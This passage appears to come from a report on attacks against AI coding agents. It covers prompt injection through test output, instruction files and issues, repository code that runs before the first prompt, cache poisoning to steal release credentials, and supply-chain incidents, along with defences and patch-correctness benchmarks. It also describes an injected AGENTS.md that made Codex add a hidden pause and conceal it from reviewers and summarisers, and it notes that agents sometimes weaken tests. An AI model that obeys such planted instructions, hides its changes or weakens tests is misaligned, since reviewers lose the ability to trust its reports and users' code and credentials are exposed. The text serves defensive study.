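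The reason for the difference is less certain. The attack texts in the paper's appendix read like messages from a test program about a failure that has just happened. Such a message fits the output of a failed test but looks odd in a guide written earlier. If the texts in this comparison had the same style, some of the difference comes from how well they suited each location. An attacker who wrote a text for the guide might do better than 2 to 9 percent. Either way, the result agrees with GitInject, where the same instruction failed in a pull request description and succeeded in an instruction file.

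### Codex, Claude Code and instructions to be careful

The commercial agents resisted attacks better than the minimal one. On the Python application, Fu and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 61.3 percent of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4-mini, compared with 84.7 percent against the minimal agent with the same model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 58.7 percent for Claude Code and 98.0 percent for the minimal agent. Both commercial agents ran in their default configurations, which allowed the harmful actions without human approval in this setup.

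Nearly all of the improvement for Codex, and most of it for Claude Code, came from three of the ten attacks: reading the list of local accounts, changing file permissions and adding a login key. These attacks almost never worked on either product. The other seven still succeeded in about 85 percent of runs on each product.

Even the resistance to those three attacks depended partly on wording. The original messages named specific commands and sensitive locations. When the researchers described the same steps in more general terms, the success rates rose to between 33 and 73 percent on Codex and to 40 percent on Claude Code. The products had apparently reacted to alarming words as well as to the actions. David C warns about this weakness in lists of bad phrases. With 15 runs per attack, 40 percent means six successes, so the exact rates are uncertain.

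An attacker who controls a live service can also respond to what the agent does. In one attack, the attacker used the service's error message to tell the agent to keep rebuilding and retesting until the hundredth attempt. Successful attacks of this kind used about 2,000 times as many tokens as the normal task. The minimal agent had no step limit, and a simple one would prevent most of the extra token use. In a smaller experiment, an agent that had received a hostile message wrote it into a new test file. A fresh agent ran that file, obeyed the message and planted it again for the next agent. This continued through all five planned agents, which shows how output that steers one agent can become a change left behind for later ones.

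Fu and colleagues tested two additions to the agent's prompt as defences. One was a general warning that test failures and tool output may contain unsafe instructions. The other listed forbidden actions, such as reading secrets, sending data out and changing permissions. To measure how the defences affected harmless requests, the researchers paired each attack with a harmless request that arrived in the same way.

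| Addition to the prompt | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.7% | 100% |
| General warning | GPT-5.4-mini | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 60.7% |
| List of forbidden actions | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3% | 20.7% |

The general warning was nearly useless for Claude. The list worked, but the people who wrote it knew which ten attacks it had to stop, and an attacker could look for an action it leaves out.

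The list would cause fewer refusals of harmless requests in everyday use than it did here, because these requests were designed to resemble the attacks and most everyday debugging does not involve login keys or file permissions. One request, which appeared in the output of a failed test, was to add a login key for the project's build system, and a cautious developer might refuse that too. But both models also refused, in all 15 runs, to create a harmless test entry through the application's own interface, and a project could hardly use an agent that refuses such requests.

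The researchers suggest a different kind of defence, which they did not build. The system around the model would record who controls the service that sent a message and block actions outside that party's authority. The partner club's server could then influence how the agent formats a date but not what it does with the developer's keys.

### A dependency that rewrites the agent's instructions

A malicious package can access the victim's files directly because it runs on the same machine as the agent, whereas the hostile service in CARI never touches them. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which its security researchers wrote a malicious library and used it in a small program that prints a greeting. A developer asked Codex to change the greeting. When the program ran, the library detected that it was in a Codex environment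 and wrote a new AGENTS.md file into the project folder. On an ordinary developer's machine, it did nothing unusual.

Codex loaded the file as project guidance and followed it. It added a five-minute pause to the start of the program. The file included instructions not to mention the pause in the pull request's title or description or in the commit message. Codex also added a code comment asking AI summarisers to omit it as well. The comment was meant for a second model that writes or checks pull request summaries, so one hostile file could mislead two models in a row.

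The agent's internet access was off, which Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* describes as the default for the cloud version of Codex. This did not stop the attack, because the library arrived during setup and the harmful change left as part of the pull request. In a program this small, the pause would be hard to miss for a reviewer who read the changed lines, but one who relied on the description would not learn of it. The AGENTS.md file that caused the change was untracked, meaning that it was in the folder but not in the project's recorded history, so the reviewer might never see it.

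OpenAI closed NVIDIA's report in August 2025, seven weeks after receiving it, according to Blockchain News. OpenAI concluded that the attack does not add significantly to the risk that a compromised dependency already poses. NVIDIA agrees that the attacker must already be able to run code in the project.

OpenAI is right about the harm in this test. Without help from Codex, a library that runs inside the program could pause the program for five minutes, steal whatever the program can read, or edit the source files directly.

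The reply is weaker once someone discovers the malicious library. Removing the library also removes any pause inside it, but the pause that Codex wrote stays in the project's own code, where a search for the library will not find it. A library that edits source files directly can also leave lasting changes, but its author has to write edits that work in projects they have never seen. An agent can adapt one general instruction to whatever code it finds, and it then commits the result as if a colleague had asked for it. Through the agent, even a package that developers use only for testing can change code that ships to users.

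OpenAI had a fair reason not to treat this as an urgent flaw in Codex, but its reply gives project owners little reason to ignore the flaw. The added risk would be larger if the agent had permissions that the package lacked, such as access to other repositories, but it had no such permissions in NVIDIA's test.

### Code that arrives only when the agent runs it

A scanner could in principle have found NVIDIA's instruction text inside the library, but it could not have found the attack described by Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*. The two researchers, from Mozilla's bug bounty programme 0DIN, used a repository with ordinary setup notes and a package that does not work until someone initialises it. When they asked Claude Code to get the project running, it installed the package, hit the error, and ran the initialisation step that the error message recommended.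 A script then fetched a short text from the internet and executed it as a command, which gave the attacker control of the machine with all the developer's permissions.

The attacker stored the harmful command in a record in the domain name system, the directory that computers use to look up internet addresses, so a code reviewer would find nothing harmful in the repository. The attacker could also replace the record at any time, so someone who investigated later might find a harmless one. The error message led the agent to start the process, but the code then ran without further decisions by the agent.

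The repository contains a script that downloads something and runs it. A scanner can flag that pattern without knowing what the download will be, so Hall and Engelbrecht overstate their case when they claim that no scanner would ever catch this. But many legitimate installers do the same, so the alarm would often be false. A person following the setup notes might well have run the same step, but they could have opened the script first. The agent removes that opportunity for everyone who gives it the link.

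0DIN recommends that agents show the user what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. This would help if the agent then ran exactly what it had shown. If the script fetches the content again, the attacker can serve a different version.

### Code that runs before the first prompt

Claude Code had to choose to run the setup step, but Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (August 2026) demonstrated attacks that do not involve the model at all. When a developer opens an unfamiliar repository, Codex and Claude Code ask whether to trust it. Datadog found that once the developer agrees, code from the repository can run before they type a request.

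In Codex, a repository can define its own MCP servers for outside tools, and Codex started the attacker's server as soon as the project opened. In Claude Code, a settings file in the repository changed where the agent looks for Git, the program that records a project's history. Claude Code runs Git automatically at startup to gather information about the project, so it ran the attacker's program instead. That program could pass the request on to the real Git so that everything appeared normal. Neither attack needed approval for a command. Training the model to resist injection and filtering the developer's prompt don't help here, because the harm is done before the developer enters a prompt.

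Codex had already closed a similar path through hooks, which are commands that an agent runs automatically at fixed points, such as the start of a session. Codex now requires the user to review each hook from a project before it can run, and to review it again if its definition changes. But the review covers only the definition, so an attacker can still change a script that an approved hook runs. As the MCP attack shows, a repository can also produce the same result without a hook. Datadog Security Labs notes that attackers can hide malicious code in editor tasks, environment settings and ordinary executables, among other places, and that a reviewer has to find every hiding place because an attacker needs only one.

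These two attacks can succeed even when every check works, because the developer chose to trust the repository and the products treated that as permission to use its settings. By contrast, a case from Backslash Security involved a bug, which OpenAI has fixed. In older versions of Codex, the command that shows a user what has changed could run code chosen by the repository. A clearer warning about what trust permits would also reduce the risk, but developers would still have to judge projects they have never seen.

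### Poisoned caches and the Codex release pipeline

Damage can also spread from one job to another through cached files. Compiling a large program can take a long time, so workflows often save downloaded packages and compiled parts in a cache for later workflows to restore. Cached files are not part of the repository, so they do not appear in pull requests, and reviewers do not normally read them.

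In cache poisoning, an attacker who controls a job with few permissions saves altered files to the cache, and a job with more permissions restores and runs them. The altered files then run with the second job's permissions, which may include publishing the next release. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that every workflow event used to have write access to the cache, including events that outsiders can trigger. Since June 2026, workflows triggered by those events can read the main branch's cache but not write to it.

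The change followed real attacks. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a maker of open-source tools for web developers. According to TanStack, the attackers used a cache that its build jobs trusted to steal the publish token from its CI pipeline, without needing a maintainer's password. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that the malware also reached two employees' devices at OpenAI. The attack did not require a coding agent, but an agent that reads strangers' issues gives attackers another way to take control of a poorly secured build job. The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that security researcher Adnan Khan had described such a path in the coding tool Cline before someone published an unauthorised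 version in February 2026.

In November 2026, the security company Depi published a similar chain that began with a bug report and aimed at the release of Codex itself. Worty and Madder (2026), in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*, started from a workflow in OpenAI's public repository that used Codex to put labels on new issues. Any GitHub user could trigger it, and the issue's text went straight into the agent's prompt. The chain had four stages:

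1. A hostile issue makes the agent run commands inside its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it.
2. The commands get out of the sandbox and read access tokens from the memory of the program that manages the job. The agent's own environment does not contain these tokens.
3. The tokens allow the attacker to poison the cache of a build job with more permissions, which runs the altered file during testing.
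4. From there, the attacker works towards the permission to publish a new version of the Codex package.

The safeguard around the tokens failed in much the same way as in the Copilot attack in Comment and Control.

Accounts differ on how much of this Depi proved. Worty and Madder write that they could take control of publishing the real package, "Not a demo package. Not a test environment." Antipov (2026) reports in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that Depi ran the commands and extracted the tokens in its own test environment and did not confirm the release of a malicious version. Depi also tested the sandbox escape in a mode that lets the agent write to its folder, while OpenAI's public configuration used a stricter, read-only mode. Because GitHub limits the cache, the third stage depends on the particular workflow's permissions. The early stages have solid support, but nobody has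 shown that the whole chain would have worked against OpenAI's actual setup.

OpenAI corrected the configuration so that the workflow calls a model with no tools for running commands. A hostile issue can now at worst get the wrong label. This is a better fix than a stricter prompt because labelling an issue does not require running commands. According to Antipov, OpenAI paid an initial $1,000 and was still considering the final amount in mid-November. There is no evidence that anyone tampered with the official package.

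### How common these attacks are

Security researchers look for a target that seems vulnerable, work on it until an attack succeeds, and publish the result. These demonstrations prove that attacks are possible under the stated conditions, but they don't show how many projects meet those conditions or how many attackers would attempt them.

Every run in CARI began with a hostile service, so its rates also measure only how agents behave once an attack is under way, not how often attacks occur. If one session in 10,000 contacted such a service, a success rate of 95 percent would lead to about one harmful action in 10,500 sessions. If one in ten million did, most developers would never see an attack.

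Known incidents give a minimum for how often these attacks occur. Datadog Security Labs describes a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open malicious projects, and three npm packages that installed hooks in Claude Code. TechRadar's *OpenAI Codex tool with over 29,000 downloads* describes a tool for Codex users that was harmless at first but later stole their login tokens. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same package many times.

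These incidents relied mainly on setup code and did not need to persuade a model. An attacker who can already run code on the machine often has no reason to try, which gives some support to OpenAI's reply to NVIDIA. But hostile error messages may also be harder to notice afterwards. Poisoned caches can be hard to notice too. *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted*, from trackr.live, reports that GitHub records when someone deletes a cache entry through its API but documents no event for saving one, so an investigator would not find the saving of a poisoned entry in the audit log.

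### Defences for the build and test loop

Most of the useful defences limit what code can do or which files later jobs accept. Fu and colleagues tested only defences added to the prompt, so the assessments below are based on how the attacks work, not on measured success rates.

| Defence | Route it mainly closes | What it leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned package versions | Setup code in new malicious releases | Packages that were already malicious, code fetched at run time | Someone has to manage updates, and fixes may arrive late |
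| No network while the agent works | Code fetched at run time, steering output from outside services | Packages installed earlier, harmful changes in the pull request | The agent cannot fetch packages or documentation, and some tests fail |
| Fresh environment for the final build | Leftover files and caches | Harmful code that reviewers accepted, malicious packages that the build installs again | Slower builds |
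| Protected test and configuration files | Leftover changes to instructions, settings and tests | Steering output, harmful changes to other files | A person has to make or approve legitimate changes |
| Comparing the tested files with the reviewed ones | Leftover changes that nobody reviewed | Harmful lines in the reviewed change, files deleted before the comparison | False alarms from ordinary build files |

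Pinning means that a project names the exact version of each package, so a new release cannot enter unnoticed. It would have protected a project against a library that turned malicious after the pinned version. It does nothing against the 0DIN repository, whose script stays the same while the command it fetches changes. Pinning also stops security fixes from arriving automatically. As a compromise, GitHub's update tool Dependabot now waits until a release has been out for at least three days before proposing it, but proposes security updates at once, according to GitHub. The delay gives others time to notice a malicious release, but does not help if nobody notices within three days.

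Version 12 of npm also stops packages from running scripts during installation unless the user approves them. Switching off install scripts blocks only attacks that use them, although GitHub's *Defending against dependency supply chain attacks* says that it blocks supply chain attacks completely. NVIDIA's library wrote its file when the program called one of its functions, so this setting would not have stopped it. Some popular packages need their install scripts, so their users have to decide which ones to allow.

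Cutting off the network is most useful once the agent has everything it needs. Many projects can install their packages in advance and then let the agent work offline. The restriction has to apply to every program the agent starts and include name lookups, since 0DIN's script received its command through one. A project that tests its connection to a partner's server cannot work fully offline, but it can use a local imitation of the server for most tests.

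Building the final release in a fresh environment is probably the best protection against leftover changes. The release job starts on a clean machine, takes only the reviewed code and does not restore anything that the agent's job could have written. It has to download and compile everything again, and this extra work is modest for a weekly release but noticeable for a team that publishes many times a day. GitHub has added a cache-mode setting that limits each job's access to the cache, so a team can use caches to speed up everyday tests and exclude them from releases.

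Restricting only the agent's file access can leave its instructions exposed. Blockchain News lists such restrictions among NVIDIA's recommendations, but in NVIDIA's test the library, not the agent, wrote AGENTS.md. Protection therefore has to cover writes by packages and tests as well, for example by making the file read-only for everything that runs in the environment. The agent could also load its instructions from the main branch before any project code runs and ignore later versions. Protecting test files helps even when there is no attack, because agents sometimes weaken tests on their own. Many honest tasks require new or changed tests, so a project can let the agent add tests freely and require approval only for edits to existing ones.

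The last defence compares a fingerprint of every file in the tested folder with the version that reviewers saw. In NVIDIA's test, it would have revealed the untracked AGENTS.md file. It would not have flagged the pause, which was in the pull request for anyone to read. Ordinary builds create hundreds of files that are not in the repository, and the comparison has to ignore them or nobody will read its warnings. An attacker can hide a file in an ignored folder, so the comparison works best when the final build deletes those folders and creates them again.

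## Incidents involving trusted contributors and accounts

Copilot cloud agent works only for users with write access, and in the GitInject tests a filter that accepted only trusted authors stopped all nine pull request attacks. Both are permission gates, which check an account's rights before an agent starts work. A permission gate can show which account triggered the agent, but not who wrote the text that the agent then reads, whether the account's owner is the one using it, or whether that person means well.

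An attacker can therefore get past a working gate in three ways. They can write a plausible issue and wait for an unsuspecting maintainer to hand it to the agent, as in the booking calendar example. They can hijack a trusted account or steal a credential used to publish releases. Or they can be an insider who misuses legitimate access, such as an angry employee or a volunteer who spent years earning the maintainers' trust in order to exploit it.

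The other safeguards hold up differently in each situation:

| Safeguard | Outsider's text that a maintainer passes on | Hijacked account or credential | Hostile insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission gate | Lets the request through | Lets the request through | Lets the request through |
| Hidden-text filter for issues and comments | Still applies | Applies, but the attacker can commit a file instead | Applies, but the insider can commit a file instead |
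| Scanners on the agent's patch | Still apply | Apply only if the change goes through the agent | Apply, unless the insider has the right to turn them off |
| Approval by a second person | Still applies | Applies to protected branches, but not to a release published with a stolen token | Applies, but the second person probably trusts the author |

A stolen release credential bypasses the most safeguards because its holder can publish a package without changing the repository. There is then no issue to filter and no patch to scan or review.

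### The prompt in Amazon's Q extension

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant that runs as an extension in the VS Code editor. In July 2025, AWS, Amazon's cloud division, released version 1.84.0 with an attacker's prompt in it. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the prompt contained instructions to delete local files and cloud resources, presented as a system cleanup.

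An attacker used an automatic build to get code into the Amazon Q Developer extension for Visual Studio Code. AWS's build service, CodeBuild, could run code from a stranger's pull request, and that code could read the repository's access token from the build machine's memory (AWS, 2025). The attacker took a token this way. The token had the wrong scope, which allowed the attacker to commit code to the extension's repository (AWS, *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code*, 2025). The next release included that code automatically.

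The attacker broke in without using Amazon Q, but intended to use it afterwards to do damage on customers' machines. A filter for text from outsiders would have been of little use because the prompt arrived inside the vendor's own software.

AWS found that the malicious code did not execute because of a syntax error and did not change any customer's systems. Wiz, a cloud security company, writes in *CodeBreach* that the code did execute on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Both accounts can be right if the code started running but stopped before deleting anything. Either way, the attacker's mistake, rather than a safeguard, protected customers. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the commit to 13 July, the release to 17 July and the discovery to 23 July. But AWSInsider dates an AWS bulletin about the attempt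 to 19 July, so it is unclear when AWS first knew.

AWS replaced the credentials, withdrew the release and published a clean version. It also made CodeBuild's memory harder to read, but it concedes that a build runs contributors' code and gives that code access to everything in the build environment. It therefore strongly advises against automatically building pull requests from untrusted contributors. One recommended setting builds pull requests only from trusted users, which is another permission gate.

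These gates can also fail. Researchers later showed AWS that one such gate, a filter based on account IDs, had the wrong scope in AWS's own projects. AWS (2026) checked its logs and concluded that nobody else had exploited the error.

### The unauthorised Cline release

According to *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026), its developers added a workflow in December 2025 in which Claude sorted new issues, and they let any GitHub user start it by posting one. The agent could run shell commands. It couldn't change the code, but its workflow shared a cache with the nightly release job, so an attacker could poison the cache and reach the publishing credentials.

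Adnan Khan, who discovered the flaw, describes it in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan. The workflow used Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. In a copy of Cline's repository, the model ran Khan's test code in every attempt. A low average attack success rate across many scenarios is evidently a poor guide to the risk in one badly configured workflow.

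Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and sent several more messages, without getting a useful answer. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and started replacing its credentials. Someone deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line version. Cline checked npm's overview page, which listed no active tokens, and believed it had revoked them all. A day later an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. On 17 February someone used the still-active token to publish version 2.3.0.

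Cline required a maintainer's approval for production releases, but the stolen token belonged to the nightly release process. npm ties tokens to a package, and Cline published nightly and production versions as the same package, so the nightly token worked for both. The attacker never changed the source repository, so reviewing every pull request would not have revealed the attack.

The attacker probably got in through the issue-sorting agent, but nobody has proved it. Khan found failed nightly builds from 31 January to 3 February with signs of cache poisoning, and he calls the issue workflow the most obvious path. These failures came before *Clinejection* was published, though it was public by the time of the release. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* reports that an account with a name resembling GitHub's own automation account opened and closed a series of test issues on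 31 January. The dates are consistent with an attack through the agent, but they don't show what the agent did with those issues.

The release was available for about eight hours. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for, and Rizwan found no other change. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations. The harm was low only because the attacker chose a harmless program, and the same token could have been used to publish malware.

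Cline has since removed its AI workflows for issues and stopped using caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials. It now obtains credentials for each npm release, and when it revokes an old credential, it tests that credential instead of relying on an overview page.

### The redirected Action tags

GitHub workflows use ready-made steps called actions, which other people often maintain. A workflow usually refers to an action by a tag, a version label such as "v3" that the action's maintainers can point to different code.

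*actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* (Sharma, 2026) reports that on 18 May 2026 an attacker moved all 53 tags of a popular action for managing issues to malicious commits in a little over three minutes. Twenty minutes later, the attacker did the same to all 15 tags of a second action from the same organisation. The new code read a workflow's secrets from memory and sent them to the attacker. Each tag pointed to its own commit, with a message that imitated the maintainers' style. None of these commits belonged to a branch of the project, so there was no pull request to review.

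Workflows that referred to a tag ran the attacker's code the next time they started, even though their own repositories had not changed. Those that used a full commit hash, which identifies one exact version of the code, were safe.

No coding agent took part in this attack, but project owners build the workflows that run agents from the same kind of ready-made steps. Even if a project restricts its agent to trusted users, a malicious step in the same workflow can steal the agent's keys.

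It is not known how the attacker gained the right to move the tags. A researcher at the security company Socket, quoted by The Hacker News, links the attack to a wider campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud because both sent stolen data to the same address. GitHub disabled the action's repository, which stopped new thefts, but anyone whose workflow had already run the code still had to replace their credentials.

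Pinning a plugin to a full commit protects users only if the software checks that the installed code matches that commit. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, summarises a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026. Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI accepted plugins pinned to a reviewed commit without making this check. Anthropic and OpenAI have fixed the malfunction in their products.

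### Trusted accounts that plant agent settings

In June 2026 an attacker used a trusted account to plant files for coding agents in a Microsoft repository. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, describes a commit to Azure's durabletask project from a contributor's account that attackers had already used in May to publish malicious packages. The commit message described a code change, but the commit only added five files. One contained a program that steals credentials, and the other four made Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code run it when a developer opened the project.

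Only the file for Cursor relied on the model to run the program. It was a project rule, in plain English, that described doing so as a required setup step. The files for Claude Code and Gemini CLI used session-start hooks, and VS Code ran a task as soon as someone opened the folder.

SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* found the same hooks in 123 repositories, a minimum because GitHub's code search covers only indexed default branches. The attacker changed five repositories of a single maintainer within 49 seconds. SafeDep attributes the durabletask commit to a stolen token, but Kurmi leaves three explanations open: Microsoft may not have replaced all the credentials after the May attack, the malware may have infected the contributor again, or the attacker may have used another person's token and entered this contributor's name as the author.

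GitHub's automated system disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Kurmi examines a malicious commit in only one of them, so the shutdown does not show that all 73 were infected. It also made the official action for deploying Azure Functions unavailable, and more than 20 developers reported that their deployments had stopped working.

Attackers can also take over a coding session that a trusted developer has already started. A post by Trent summarises a report by the security company Mandiant on such an intrusion at a software provider. The hijacked assistant recommended a malicious package, which stole access tokens after installation. A worm then spread to about 100 internal repositories. Trent doesn't explain how the attacker took over the session. If the summary is accurate, a check on who started the session would have found a legitimate developer.

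### Earned trust in xz and jqwik

The best-known case of an attacker patiently earning trust as a contributor is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. No coding agent was involved. In late 2021 an account named Jia Tan began sending the project useful patches. Other accounts, which may have belonged to the same attacker, complained about slow progress and pressed the overworked maintainer, Lasse Collin, to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and later published releases.

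Two releases of XZ Utils in February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that could give its owner control of servers through SSH, the usual program for remote login. Most of the hostile code was in the repository, disguised as test data, but the script that activated it was only in the downloadable release archives, where fewer people would look. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then, it had mainly reached test versions of Linux distributions.

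In the xz case, every permission gate would have correctly let Jia Tan through, because the account had write access and the signatures on its releases were genuine. A similar insider might have an easier task with a coding agent, since they could change one line in AGENTS.md and leave the agent to write the insecure code. Agents could also reduce the effort of producing the years of useful patches that earn trust. Both points about agents are speculation, since the xz case shows only that patient infiltration can work against human maintainers.

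Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) describes a protest by Johannes Link, who maintains jqwik, a testing library for Java, and opposes the use of coding agents. In May 2026 he released a version that, during tests, printed an instruction for agents to delete all jqwik tests and code. Special characters erased the instruction from a developer's screen but left it in the logs and in the output that agents read.

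A user noticed the message two days later, after an automatic update. In the one documented encounter, Claude Code flagged the instruction, refused to follow it and traced it to the library. After complaints, Link released a milder version that tells agents not to use the library and to ignore its test results. This version hides the message only if a user turns that option on.

Snyk calls the jqwik incident the first clear case of a maintainer using prompt injection as a supply chain weapon. Link was an insider in jqwik but an outsider to the projects that installed it, so their permission gates never applied to him. The case is weak evidence about insiders who want to stay hidden, because Link named the responsible function for its purpose and defended the message once a user found it.

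### What the remedies do against a willing insider

Most of the usual remedies work well against stolen credentials and less well against someone who is supposed to have access.

Two-person approval is most effective against an insider acting alone, who then needs an accomplice or a reviewer who misses the problem. It doesn't cover changes that bypass approval, so it would not have stopped the Cline release. A project with one maintainer can't use it, and an insider with administrator rights may be able to suspend it.

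The rule has another gap when agents are involved. GitHub bars whoever asked Copilot for a pull request, or created the automation behind it, from approving the work, but it doesn't bar the author of the issue. An insider at the calendar project could post the harmful issue from a second account, and a colleague could assign it to the agent in good faith. The colleague then could not approve the work, but the insider could act as the independent reviewer, and that approval would count under the rule as GitHub documents it. A project could ask reviewers to check where a request came from, but the use of a second account makes that check unreliable.

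Code owners are people whose approval a repository can require for changes to particular files. For coding agents, the protected files should include AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, each product's settings folder and the list of code owners itself. SafeDep warns that most review processes ignore the settings folders. With this requirement, an insider from another team would have to convince someone who knows what the files are for. It helps much less if the insider is a code owner, because colleagues would ask that person whether a strange line is normal.

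Code owner rules also depend on branch protection. Kurmi recommends requiring reviews and forbidding direct changes to the main branch. But according to SafeDep, the durabletask commit went to a dormant branch, so protecting only the main branch might not have stopped it.

Signed commits carry cryptographic proof of which key signed them. The commits that SafeDep examined were unsigned, so a rule requiring signatures would have rejected them on any branch it covered. Such a rule would also make it harder to enter someone else's name as the author, which is one of Kurmi's explanations for the durabletask commit. An attacker who has taken over the whole account may still be able to sign as its owner. Signatures don't stop insiders, who sign with their own keys, but they help investigators find an insider's other changes afterwards.

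Short-lived credentials expire soon after a job has used them. They would have made the Cline token useless long before 17 February, but they would not stop an attacker who controls the release job while it runs, or an insider, who receives a new credential for each job. Cline's new system also links every published version to a source commit and a workflow run. If xz had built its releases only from the repository, with such a record, Jia Tan would have had to commit the activating script. Other maintainers would then have had a chance to notice it, although they had already overlooked the disguised test data.

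The last remedy is for the system around the model to track who wrote each text the agent reads, and to limit the agent to what the least trusted of those writers may do. David C and Fu and colleagues also propose different forms of this idea. Copilot has part of it, since its commits include the name of the developer who started the task and a link to the session log, but the issue may have been written by someone else.

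Full tracking would identify an outsider who wrote the issue, unless a maintainer had retyped it. It would also have helped against jqwik, because the system would have attributed the printed message to the library, which has no authority to delete a project's tests. If an account is hijacked, the record names the wrong person. If the attacker is an insider in the project itself, the record is correct, but the agent still follows the instructions because their author has the authority that the record shows. Tracking can then only help to find everything else that person influenced.

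### Why incident reports cannot give rates

There is little public evidence of insiders manipulating coding agents. Among the cases here, only jqwik involved a person with legitimate access targeting agents, and it was a protest with no reported damage. Amazon Q and durabletask involved stolen access, Cline almost certainly did too, and xz involved no agent.

Few such attacks are on record, which could mean that they are rare or that people seldom recognise them. The incidents that became public were easy to notice. The attacker behind the Action tags moved all 68 in one evening, and the program in durabletask was a single file of more than four megabytes. But an insider who adds one misleading sentence to an instruction file leaves no malware to find, and the resulting bug looks like an ordinary mistake by the agent. A company that catches an employee doing this may also prefer to handle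 it privately.

Even with a complete list of incidents, researchers could not calculate a rate without knowing how many trusted people work with coding agents and how many projects let agents load shared instruction files. The incidents are also not independent. Kurmi and Socket's researcher connect the durabletask and Action-tag attacks to the same wider activity, so counting each report separately could make one busy group look like a general trend. Many of the reports come from companies that sell protection against these attacks. This affects which incidents they investigate and publish, though it doesn't make their technical findings wrong.

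## Measurements of errors in agent-written fixes

An insider's misleading instruction and an agent's own mistake can leave the same bug in the code. Mistakes are much easier to study, because researchers can give agents hundreds of known bugs and examine every patch they write. Nobody attacked the agents in the experiments below.

### Plausible and correct patches

A plausible patch only has to pass the available tests, while a correct patch makes the program do what it should on every input it is supposed to handle. Tests cover only a few of those inputs, and their expected outputs are sometimes wrong. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, trace the gap between plausible and correct patches back more than a decade, to repair tools that predate language models. They also warn against treating the developers' patch as the only right answer. In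 one study they cite, 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' patches.

When the bug is a security hole, an incorrect patch can leave the hole open or create another one. It can also lead the project to close the bug report while attackers can still exploit the flaw. Le, Shi and Xing (2026) argue in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* that a fix that hides the symptom and breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance. That claim is too strong if the patch stops the only attack in circulation. But people stop investigating once a report is closed, and attackers can use a public patch as a starting point.

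### A fix in the wrong place

Most tests of vulnerability repair run the patched program on an input that crashed the original, and accept any patch that stops the crash. By that measure, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol fixed 97.3 percent of the 300 bugs in SEC-bench, an established benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses one of those bugs to show why the figure is too high.

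The bug is in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler translates a program into simple instructions, and its virtual machine runs them. For function calls, the compiler passes up to 14 arguments separately but packs 15 or more into an array. The virtual machine counts the arguments to determine which form was used.

The compiler miscounted the arguments in certain assignments. In these assignments, a keyword argument and the assigned value take up two extra places, so 13 ordinary arguments make 15 in total and must be packed into an array. The compiler packed them only when there were at least 14 ordinary arguments. With exactly 13, it passed the arguments separately, but the virtual machine counted 15 and treated an ordinary value as the address of an array, so it read memory that it should not have accessed.

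The crash report pointed to the virtual machine, where the bad read happened. The developers corrected the count in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the virtual machine's code for assigning to part of a string, to make sure the value was an array. The supplied input no longer crashed the program, so the benchmark counted the bug as fixed.

Two problems remained. Assigning to part of an array, which uses a different routine, still caused the bad read. The new check also accepted a first argument that happened to be a real array. The virtual machine then treated that array as the whole list of arguments and computed a wrong answer without reporting an error.

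On SEC-bench, 81 percent of Codex's patches changed a function named in the crash report. For the 92 bugs that developers had fixed elsewhere, 64 percent of Codex's patches changed such a function and still passed.

### PatchBench

PatchBench contains 213 bugs from 32 C and C++ projects. For all of them, the developers' fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, as in mruby. The researchers moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the code around it, so that an agent could not repeat a fix from its training data. On SEC-bench, about a quarter of the agents' patches had been nearly identical to the developers'. Some of these matches may be coincidence, since there are only a few ways to write a short fix.

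Each patch goes through three stages of checking:

1. The original input must no longer cause a crash.
2. Other inputs that trigger the same bug must not cause one either. The researchers found these with fuzzers, programs that generate large numbers of varied inputs. One fuzzer, which starts from the original input and explores nearby paths, found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per bug.
3. The program must still behave properly on harmless inputs. It must show no new memory errors, give the same output as a version with a manually checked fix, and pass the project's own tests.

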